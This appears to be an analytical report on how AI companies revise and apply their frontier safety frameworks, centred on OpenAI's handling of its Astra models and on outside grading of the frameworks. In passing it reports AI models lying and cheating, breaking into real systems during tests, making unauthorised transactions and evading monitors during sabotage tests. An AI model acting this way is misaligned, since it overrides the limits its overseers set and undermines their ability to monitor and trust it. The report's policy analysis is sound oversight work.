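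The framework may still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI had relied on Astra's good alignment as a safeguard. If the successor was equally capable but less obedient, the Safety Advisory Group might have found the new model's safeguards insufficient. That would fit the facts, but Jain described a failure of alignment and reliability, not a finding under the framework. The most likely explanation is that a newer company standard stopped the release.

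This is the only decision examined here in which OpenAI cancelled a launch altogether, and it did so under an unpublished rule. OpenAI seems to have applied the rule strictly, but a company can also relax an unpublished rule without anybody noticing. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October with the same faults, the public would have had no threshold to compare it with.

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and says that the company is working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would make the decision earlier, because staff would have to make a case for safety while they could still change the training, instead of discovering a problem only weeks before launch.

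### Anthropic continues without a pause

Anthropic faced similar evidence that summer and reached a different decision. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to set up false identities online and to plant harmful code in open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of this behaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

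Those numbers show that the problem was not confined to OpenAI. They do not establish that Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, because they are counts rather than rates and depend on how often the institute tested each model and under what conditions.

In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI announced a slowdown a few days later. Axios contrasted the two positions in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" but still judged the risk worth taking.

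The higher rating did not force a pause because version 3 of Anthropic's policy attaches no action to a move from "very low" to "low". For misaligned models in important roles, Anthropic plans to describe the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to be able to make a strong argument for safety, but does not guarantee it. The policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so Mythos 5's skill at hacking could not force a pause either.

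Anthropic's thresholds used to have more direct consequences. In May 2025 it activated safeguards for Claude Opus 4 at ASL-3, the third level on its old scale, as a precaution before it had established that the model needed them. The current policy still applies those protections to models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. So a threshold can still determine which safeguards a model gets, but it is much less likely to stop a release.

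Risk Reports also have less influence over any single launch because of their timing. Anthropic publishes one only every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve a release, but a full Risk Report may come months later, when withdrawing the model would be much harder than delaying its release would have been.

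Anthropic makes one binding promise to delay. If it has a model that could automate AI research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so with a rival as close as OpenAI, it may never apply. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

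This doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to continue. Its executives may have had good evidence that their safeguards would hold, and the breaches happened in tests, not in ordinary use. OpenAI also had an unusually bad incident to respond to. But the comparison suggests that a rating changes a decision mainly when the framework already ties a specific action to it. OpenAI's rules made a Critical rating hard to ignore, whereas Anthropic could raise its risk estimate and continue.

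### Commercial pressure and the delays

Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a strong reason to keep releasing better models. OpenAI released three models in September and had planned a fourth for October, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as a "generational leap" and suggested that people might later see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

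The delays are evidence that OpenAI did not always give in to this pressure. It gave up two weeks of important training and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It used computing power for monitoring, withheld valuable functions from most customers, and abandoned a model that was better than anything it was selling. It did much of this just after its main competitor publicly said it saw no need to slow down. OpenAI says the new security rules caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figure.

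However, safety and profit sometimes favored the same choices, so an executive who cared only about money might have made some of them too. Another break-in shortly before a share sale could have done OpenAI far more financial damage than losing a few weeks of training. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also cost less than it might seem, because customers already had a flagship model less than a month old.

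The delays were also short. A harder test would be a model whose safeguards needed another year of work while a competitor was already selling something similar. OpenAI seems to doubt that companies can handle such a situation alone. In October, it called for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by the leading developers and government measures that change their incentives.

Such a delay would also test the decision bodies in a way the events of 2026 did not. OpenAI's management chose to slow Astra and shelve its successor, and Anthropic's chose to continue. No board publicly overruled a chief executive in these cases, so there is still no example of directors stopping a release that management wanted.

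## How companies revise their own frameworks

Companies write the rules for their own release decisions and revise them often. OpenAI has replaced its framework once and said it will revise it again. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revision is unavoidable, since a rule written in 2023 for chatbots may not suit an agent that works alone for a day. But a promise about a future model does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it when that model arrives.

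### OpenAI's release rule in 2023 and 2025

Both versions of OpenAI's framework allow the company to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough, but they differ in how OpenAI has to show that they are.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rates | Risk, once without safeguards and once with them | Capability |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Only if the score with safeguards is medium or below | At High or above, only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
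| Further development | Only if the score with safeguards is high or below | At Critical, only with sufficient safeguards, and not before OpenAI has specified what they must achieve |
| Evidence on safeguards | The same tests, repeated with safeguards on | A separate report on each route to harm |

The 2023 ceiling was concrete because OpenAI had described each level. A high score in cybersecurity meant that a model could build valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help. If an outsider had shown that a released model could do this, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was selling the model. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken the 2025 rule, because only OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

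In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) restated the old ceiling in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. It dropped the ceiling two months later, shortly before models began to approach it. In the change log, OpenAI explained that it was removing the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is an odd description, because one of those levels had marked the limit for release. OpenAI may have meant that the limit had never blocked a release, since it wrote in the same document that its models had so far been safe to release because of their own limitations. It also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems for which that would no longer be true.

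As Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the new structure is more sensible than repeating the capability tests. But OpenAI could have fixed the method while keeping a ceiling, for example by requiring that skilled attackers fail to get high-level help within a set number of hours.

### Could OpenAI have released Astra under the 2023 rule?

OpenAI's 2023 framework might or might not have allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, depending on how several of its provisions are interpreted. Cybersecurity may not be the hardest part of that question.

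Astra might not have been rated critical in cybersecurity under OpenAI's 2023 wording. One route to critical then required working zero-day exploits "across all software projects". The 2025 revision lowered this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra broke a browser and an operating system, but outside testers reported no success against fully hardened targets, so nobody has shown that it meets the 2023 requirement. The other route, inventing and carrying out new attack strategies from a broad goal, is the same in both versions. OpenAI explained Astra's rating mainly by its zero-days, and on that evidence the 2023 rating would probably have been high.

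A model rated high or critical had to score medium or below with its safeguards on before release. Medium is a fairly generous limit, since a model at that level can more than double a hacker's speed at tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack. The public version of Astra failed almost all the tasks in which defenders have to build a demonstration attack, and OpenAI had added protections against the jailbreaks it had found. Scores under the 2023 text were based on the "worst known case", so jailbreaks that nobody had found would not have counted. The public version could plausibly have scored medium, at least until someone found another serious jailbreak.

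The version for vetted defenders is a harder case because it completed nearly all of the same tasks. Repeating the capability tests on it would have given roughly the score of a model with no safeguards. OpenAI would have had to rely on a note in brackets, which says that limiting a release to trusted parties could be "a potentially effective mitigation" but doesn't explain how vetting changes a test score. OpenAI could have given defenders this version if vetting counts, but not if only the model's behaviour counts.

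The largest obstacle is probably model autonomy, a category that OpenAI split up in 2025. A model scored high if it could do new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trains a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol had already run the later stages of another model's training, and Astra is more capable than Sol, so it is hard to see how Astra could have scored below high.

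Safeguards offer little help here, because customers pay for the same skill that produces the high score. In OpenAI's mock scorecard from 2023, safeguards lowered a model's autonomy by making it unable to chain actions together. A coding agent with that safeguard would be useless. OpenAI could reply that the danger lay in its own research code, which customers cannot reach, so a release adds little danger. That would be a reasonable argument about risk, but it would not satisfy the 2023 rule, which set a limit on the score.

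Two other requirements could have mattered. OpenAI would have needed a persuasion score, but it stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. For a model that was critical before safeguards, it would also have needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-level tasks without being instructed to. Astra's alignment results were better than its predecessor's. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, which makes evidence from monitoring less dependable.

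The 2023 rule would probably have permitted a limited release of Astra's hacking skills, if vetting counted as a safeguard. A general release of Astra as an autonomous research and coding agent would have been much harder to justify. OpenAI did not have to make that case under the 2025 rule, because it rated self-improvement below High.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early signs that Astra might be Critical as reasons for a broader approach.

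According to Constantin, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had not been monitoring the model involved in the break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do. Better thresholds alone would not fix this problem, because a rule based on a capability rating gives little protection when the rating is too low.

OpenAI had not published a new version of its framework by early December. It released guidelines on training runs in September, and on 18 November it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from research through internal use to release. Together, these posts contain much of what a new framework would presumably cover. But a company can describe its practice in a post without promising to continue it, and readers now have to work out for themselves which statements are commitments.

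OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not promised to, so it broke no rule by releasing Astra before the update. However, it set the standard for its first Critical model while preparing to launch that model, which is what a framework is supposed to prevent.

### Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to version 3

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safety and security measures kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy required safeguards for each capability threshold. Anthropic had defined the level 3 safeguards in detail but left most of those for higher levels open.

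Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, divides this commitment in two. Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take whatever other companies do. It also recommends a more ambitious set of safeguards for the whole industry, matched to particular capabilities. Anthropic no longer promises to meet these recommendations on its own, but it must discuss in its Risk Reports the gap between them and its own protections.

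Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had done little to persuade anyone else to act, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Its example was protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible" and thought would probably require help from national security agencies.

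Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, because a company that wanted only to avoid embarrassment could have weakened the undefined levels without most people noticing.

The new Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to preserve some of the old pressure on staff. It sets dated but explicitly nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them.

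The goals vary in quality. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, and Anthropic met it within six weeks by launching them. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Another goal was to develop a way of finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. A company can miss a goal like that, which makes it more useful than a promise to begin something, but missing it would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model.

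The version history, which Anthropic keeps on its website, shows how much smaller the other revisions were.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible rules; tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes with moderate resources; research threshold split in two |
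| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the level 3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Full rewrite, with the Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

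Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the policy changes since the previous report, including those to the thresholds for automated research and new weapons, the dates a Risk Report must cover, and what the company may redact. None of the updates since February has restored the old commitment. Version 3.1's statement about pausing adds no duty, since Anthropic was already free to pause.

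### What happens when a competitor is less careful

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must verify the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. It must also share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

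OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the trigger as a rival releasing such a system. The framework itself is broader and also covers a rival that only develops one. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

The conditions restrain OpenAI less than their number suggests. If a rival's safeguards blocked only half of all harmful requests and OpenAI's blocked 90 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be more protective. It could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Both conditions become easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get weaker. The strongest restraint may be the duty to announce the change, since any company would be reluctant to explain it. OpenAI did not rely on this clause in its public case for releasing Astra.

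Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2.2, had a similar exception. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3 reverses this. Anthropic has no general duty to stop, and must delay only if it has both a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence of a significant lead. Axios quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

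The difference matters when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival has done worse, while Anthropic can continue until it has clear evidence that no rival is close. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's requires executives to get approval from the board and the Trust if their case depends heavily on the behaviour of rivals.

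### The dispute over version 3

Mowshowitz argues that other people had relied on Anthropic's promises and that the company broke them as they began to constrain it. The dates support his claim about the timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a full argument about the risks of misalignment, and Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after that statement.

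Anthropic did not avoid that task, because it had already decided to write a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 without waiting for a clear answer. The safeguards for higher levels were a more demanding problem. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels" because it doubted that it could meet the safeguard requirements alone. Its critics give a similar account of the change but disagree with Anthropic about whether that reason was good enough.

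Version 3's lead author answers that the old commitments distorted safety work, because when a launch depends on meeting the exact terms of a rule, staff will put their effort into those terms even where something else would reduce the risk more. Anthropic's review of its first year gives a small example. The company finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and it had to record this as a failure to follow the policy. It later doubled the interval between rounds so that staff would not rush.

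The example supports a more sensible deadline, but it doesn't show that the commitment to hold back a dangerous model was distorting anything. Anthropic also credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons requests, and the policy had that effect because a launch depended on the filters. Some of the apparent distortion may be the pressure that any binding rule puts on the people who have to follow it.

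The lead author also says that the policy was never a promise to pause alone. The wording partly supports this. Version 2.2 gave Anthropic an exit if competitors were careless, and both METR and Karnofsky had described such an escape clause when the idea was new. Anyone who thought Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did had misread the policy.

But the old policy's opening sentence promised not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and it did not mention other companies. Axios also described the old policy as a commitment to pause training. Anthropic would have had to use the exception, and admit it publicly, to go ahead without the required safeguards. Under version 3 it needs no exception. This is a loss for anyone who relied on the old text, even if it promised less than they believed.

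The Centre for the Governance of AI takes a position between the two. It would rather a company be honest about what it can do than retain a promise it expects to break, but it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

That had not clearly happened by December 2026. Google DeepMind added lower thresholds two months after version 3 appeared. In August, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra even though Anthropic saw no need to slow down. But neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI has yet faced the problem Anthropic described, needing a safeguard it could not build alone, so the worry remains unresolved. OpenAI's promised rewrite will be a better test.

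### Do the rules loosen as models approach them?

Companies have both tightened and loosened their frameworks in revisions to date, though critics of voluntary frameworks often suspect that companies keep a limit only until a model is about to reach it.

| Date | Company | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Twice as long between tests | Better tracking of compliance |
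| March 2025 | Anthropic | | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No fixed ceiling for release; persuasion no longer tracked; a competitor clause | Lower bar for Critical in cybersecurity; safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Weaker security standard against insiders | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No general promise to hold back without adequate safeguards | Regular Risk Reports; public goals |
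| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | | Lower thresholds in two areas, which require an assessment of residual risk |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | | Wider monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment during training, not yet in the framework |

OpenAI's thresholds for biology also became looser in one respect. In 2023, a model scored High if it helped an expert develop any new kind of threat, because even a weak threat could be an early sign of something worse. Since the 2025 revision, such help counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. The same revision made OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold easier to reach.

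Anthropic's May 2025 change fits the suspicion best. Its level 3 security standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated, state-controlled insiders. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. That same month it activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time, so the company narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

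The lower threshold for Critical in cybersecurity is the best counterexample. If OpenAI had kept the words "all software projects", Astra would probably have stayed below the threshold. Astra met the new wording 16 months after OpenAI adopted it, which led the company to restrict the model and delay parts of its development. But OpenAI chose that wording well before it had a model that could meet it, so the change required no sacrifice at the time.

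Most of the stricter changes require a company to notice, measure or disclose more, while most of the looser ones affect what it must do after it finds a danger. The two largest looser changes, OpenAI's in April 2025 and Anthropic's in February 2026, each removed a fixed condition for going ahead. Each company made its change when it could see that its next models might make the condition burdensome.

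The timing of a revision does not prove its motive, because a company learns that a threshold is badly worded mainly when one of its models gets close to it. Honest corrections would therefore tend to come at the same time as convenient ones, but the two should differ in what replaces the old rule. An honest correction could replace a limit that did not work with a new one, as OpenAI did with its wording for Critical. When OpenAI dropped its release ceiling and Anthropic dropped its general promise, each replaced a limit with its own judgement of whether the risk was acceptable.

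## What is published, and how outsiders grade it

Anyone can compare two versions of a framework, because companies publish both. The evidence behind a particular release is harder to see, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the system card, the report a company publishes with a model.

### What readers can see of a release

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is long and includes results that reflect badly on the company. For example, OpenAI found that in deliberately difficult simulations of office work, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests, even when it had instructions on when to ask for approval.

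OpenAI revised the card several times in September. It replaced Astra's scores on a group of health tests because it had set up the tests wrongly. It removed a chart about models that reason about how a test will be graded, "to reduce confusion". Six days after the release, it expanded the alignment section to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

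None of these corrections changed a risk level. But good alignment was one of OpenAI's main safeguards for Astra, so the fuller warning would have been more useful on release day. OpenAI dates and describes each change, which is good practice, but its list doesn't give the old health scores. It is also hard to track progress from one card to the next, because OpenAI may test a later version of an older model and report a different score than it did at launch.

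The card is only OpenAI's public account of the internal reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed. It shows many of the scores, but not the score each safeguard had to reach or whether anyone in the group disagreed.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose different things. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers found Google DeepMind's model cards slightly less detailed than those of the company's two main rivals.

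| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | System card, published with the model | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model | Model card |
| Risk level | A rating in each of three areas | A judgement in words, such as "low" for misalignment | Whether a model may have reached a Critical Capability Level |
| Test scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, in slightly less detail |
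| Scores that would suggest a threshold | For Astra, in biology only | Few, since Anthropic says it cannot yet specify the tests in much detail | The framework describes thresholds in words |
| Internal case for the safeguards | Private | Published in the Risk Report, with redactions | Goes to an internal governance body |

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than OpenAI does, but its redactions can remove the most important parts, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers can at least see that a redacted document is missing something, whereas omissions from a system card are usually invisible to anyone outside the company.

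Other companies publish much less. The Index's reviewers wrote that Meta does not disclose its thresholds and that xAI gives no data on AI research ability. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had published no framework by June 2026.

### Late, missing and thin reports

In 2025, critics sometimes had no report to assess. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and did not publish a model card until some weeks later. The company explained that the first release was experimental, but people outside Google were already using the model.

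xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. When xAI published the final version in August, it had removed those thresholds.

Other reports appeared on time but did not support their conclusions. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies' test reports never justified their earlier claims that their models had no dangerous biological capabilities. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly complained that the reasoning connecting a test to a risk was "usually absent".

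Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then began to say that their most powerful models might have such capabilities. The old gap in the evidence became less important, because the companies' safety arguments now depended on safeguards rather than on the claim that the models were harmless. Outsiders find safeguards harder to check than test scores.

Disclosure has since improved at some of these companies. In the 2026 Index, Google DeepMind shared the top grade for assessing risk, and Meta had increased its own testing and its use of outside testers. xAI had updated its framework, but one reviewer still found "gaping holes" in its tests, and the company for the first time did not return the institute's survey.

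OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. For Astra, OpenAI ran a blocking alignment evaluation, then restricted access for a period before most staff could use the model for coding. These checks address the risk of early internal use, but they are OpenAI's own and don't bring outside testers in sooner.

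### How the AI Safety Index works

The latest Index appeared in July 2026 and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Staff at the institute gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

Seven reviewers, most of them professors who work on AI or its governance, then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. They used fixed standards, so every company could have received an A. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

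| Company | Overall | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D | F |
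| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

The table leaves out the areas of current harms and governance. Existential safety means preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including planning how to keep them under control.

The letter grades are less exact than they look. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text. A C+ seems to start at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If about three reviewers had each raised one of OpenAI's grades by a single step, such as from C to C+, OpenAI would have received a C+ overall. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is far too large to be explained by such small differences in grading.

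Even the leading companies did badly on some basic points. The reviewers found that none had run human uplift trials on the models assessed. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, and provide the most direct evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold like OpenAI's High in biology. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its tests.

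The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell's claim goes further than the frameworks do. The companies have given themselves more freedom to decide what is safe, but they haven't announced that they will release models they consider unsafe.

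Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index penalises open-source work, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The objection has some merit for individual indicators. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do in Seoul in 2024.

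### Scoring frameworks against older industries

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates the frameworks themselves. In a study there, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked their work. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

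| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

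Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 percent. The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best available answer to each criterion. It would score three times the median, which suggests that the typical framework falls short of what companies can currently manage.

All twelve companies did very badly on several criteria:

- No company scored above 10 percent on looking for entirely new kinds of risk.
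- No company scored above 10 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity.
- No company scored above 10 percent on setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.
- Every company scored 0 percent on promising not to interfere with what outside testers report.

Most also lacked ordinary corporate controls. Seven of the twelve scored 0 percent on internal audit, and eight scored 0 percent on having an executive in charge of risk.

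The ranking depends partly on the weights. The four parts count equally, so Anthropic's 34 percent is the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49. Without the governance score, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33 percent to 29. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest: SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 percent.

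These scores are partly out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3. SaferAI has also changed its method since its first ratings in 2024, which counted system cards and research papers as well as frameworks. That change may partly explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in 2025 than in 2024.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

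*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework would make somebody do. It borrows a method from design research, which describes how objects invite or prevent certain uses. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action.

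They conclude that the framework requests tests for only a few risks and does not require any, encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models.

Coggins and colleagues' first conclusion combines a count of risks with an argument about enforcement. They compare the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk and find that it prioritises tests related to only three. But the list includes unequal performance across groups, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, which a framework about sudden catastrophes was not meant to cover. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some of the other risks, such as bias, outside the framework.

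Coggins and colleagues were largely right that in September 2025 outsiders had no way to make OpenAI run a test. But their argument that the framework demands nothing because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" would also apply to a contract saved as a PDF. Whether the framework demands anything depends on whether anyone can enforce its text, and a law can make parts of a company's document enforceable, as California's now does.

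The second conclusion is the weakest. Coggins and colleagues infer that the framework encourages releases because OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, but removing a level only permits a release. The old framework also allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium. The paper's example, the o1 model, came out in 2024 under the old framework, so it is not evidence of what the 2025 version encourages.

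OpenAI's wording supports most of the third conclusion, since leadership can overrule or bypass the Safety Advisory Group, and the board "may reverse a decision" but has no duty to. Coggins and colleagues also say that Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped lead the board committee that oversees these decisions. They rely on a May 2024 announcement, but Altman had left the committee by the time they wrote, so it was more independent than they suggest.

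The title is accurate if a guarantee means a measure that OpenAI's leaders cannot skip. A rule can still affect what people do without guaranteeing anything, as OpenAI showed when it paused some Astra work in August 2026. But the pause depended on the people in charge, the weakness Coggins and colleagues identified. The Index recommends removing leadership's power to overrule the advisory group.

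### How much the grades can tell us

Stelling and colleagues score only what companies have written. A company can score well even if it carries out its written process badly or sets a capability threshold so high that no model reaches it in time. It can also lose marks for practices it follows but never wrote down. OpenAI lost marks for not promising to alert anyone if a model reached Critical, yet in August 2026 it told the public as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model had done so.

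Reviewers can rate the same provision well or badly depending on what they are assessing. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for having an advisory committee, while Coggins and colleagues treated that committee as evidence of weakness because leadership can ignore it. Both readings are accurate, but a reader who saw only the 90 percent might assume that the committee could stop a release.

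The Index covers more conduct, including safety incidents and benchmark results, but still relies mainly on what companies disclose. Its reviewers rated OpenAI best for testing, based on evidence up to June. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's tests. The reviewers had rewarded the range of OpenAI's tests but had little way to judge whether the company could contain them. They did note that companies paid too little attention to risks from models used internally.

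Agreement between the two sets of grades is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its section on safety frameworks, although its own reviewers decide the grades. If those indicators omit something important, both assessments may omit it too.

Criteria from older industries work better for some questions than for others. Any large company can appoint an internal auditor or an executive in charge of risk, so a zero on those criteria is hard to excuse. Calculating a tolerable probability of catastrophe is much harder, because AI companies don't have decades of accident data. The scores reflect this difference, with the best existing answers combined reaching 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analysing risks. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspiration, so their percentages are more useful for finding gaps than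 for deciding whether a company has passed.

Disclosure can help or hurt a company's reputation. Companies that don't disclose usually lose marks, as Mistral and DeepSeek did. But reviewers can find specific faults only in what a company publishes. OpenAI was the only company to disclose that outside tests ended after broad internal use began, and the reviewers criticised it for this. Its competitors may have done the same or worse without disclosing it.

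### Secrecy and low standards

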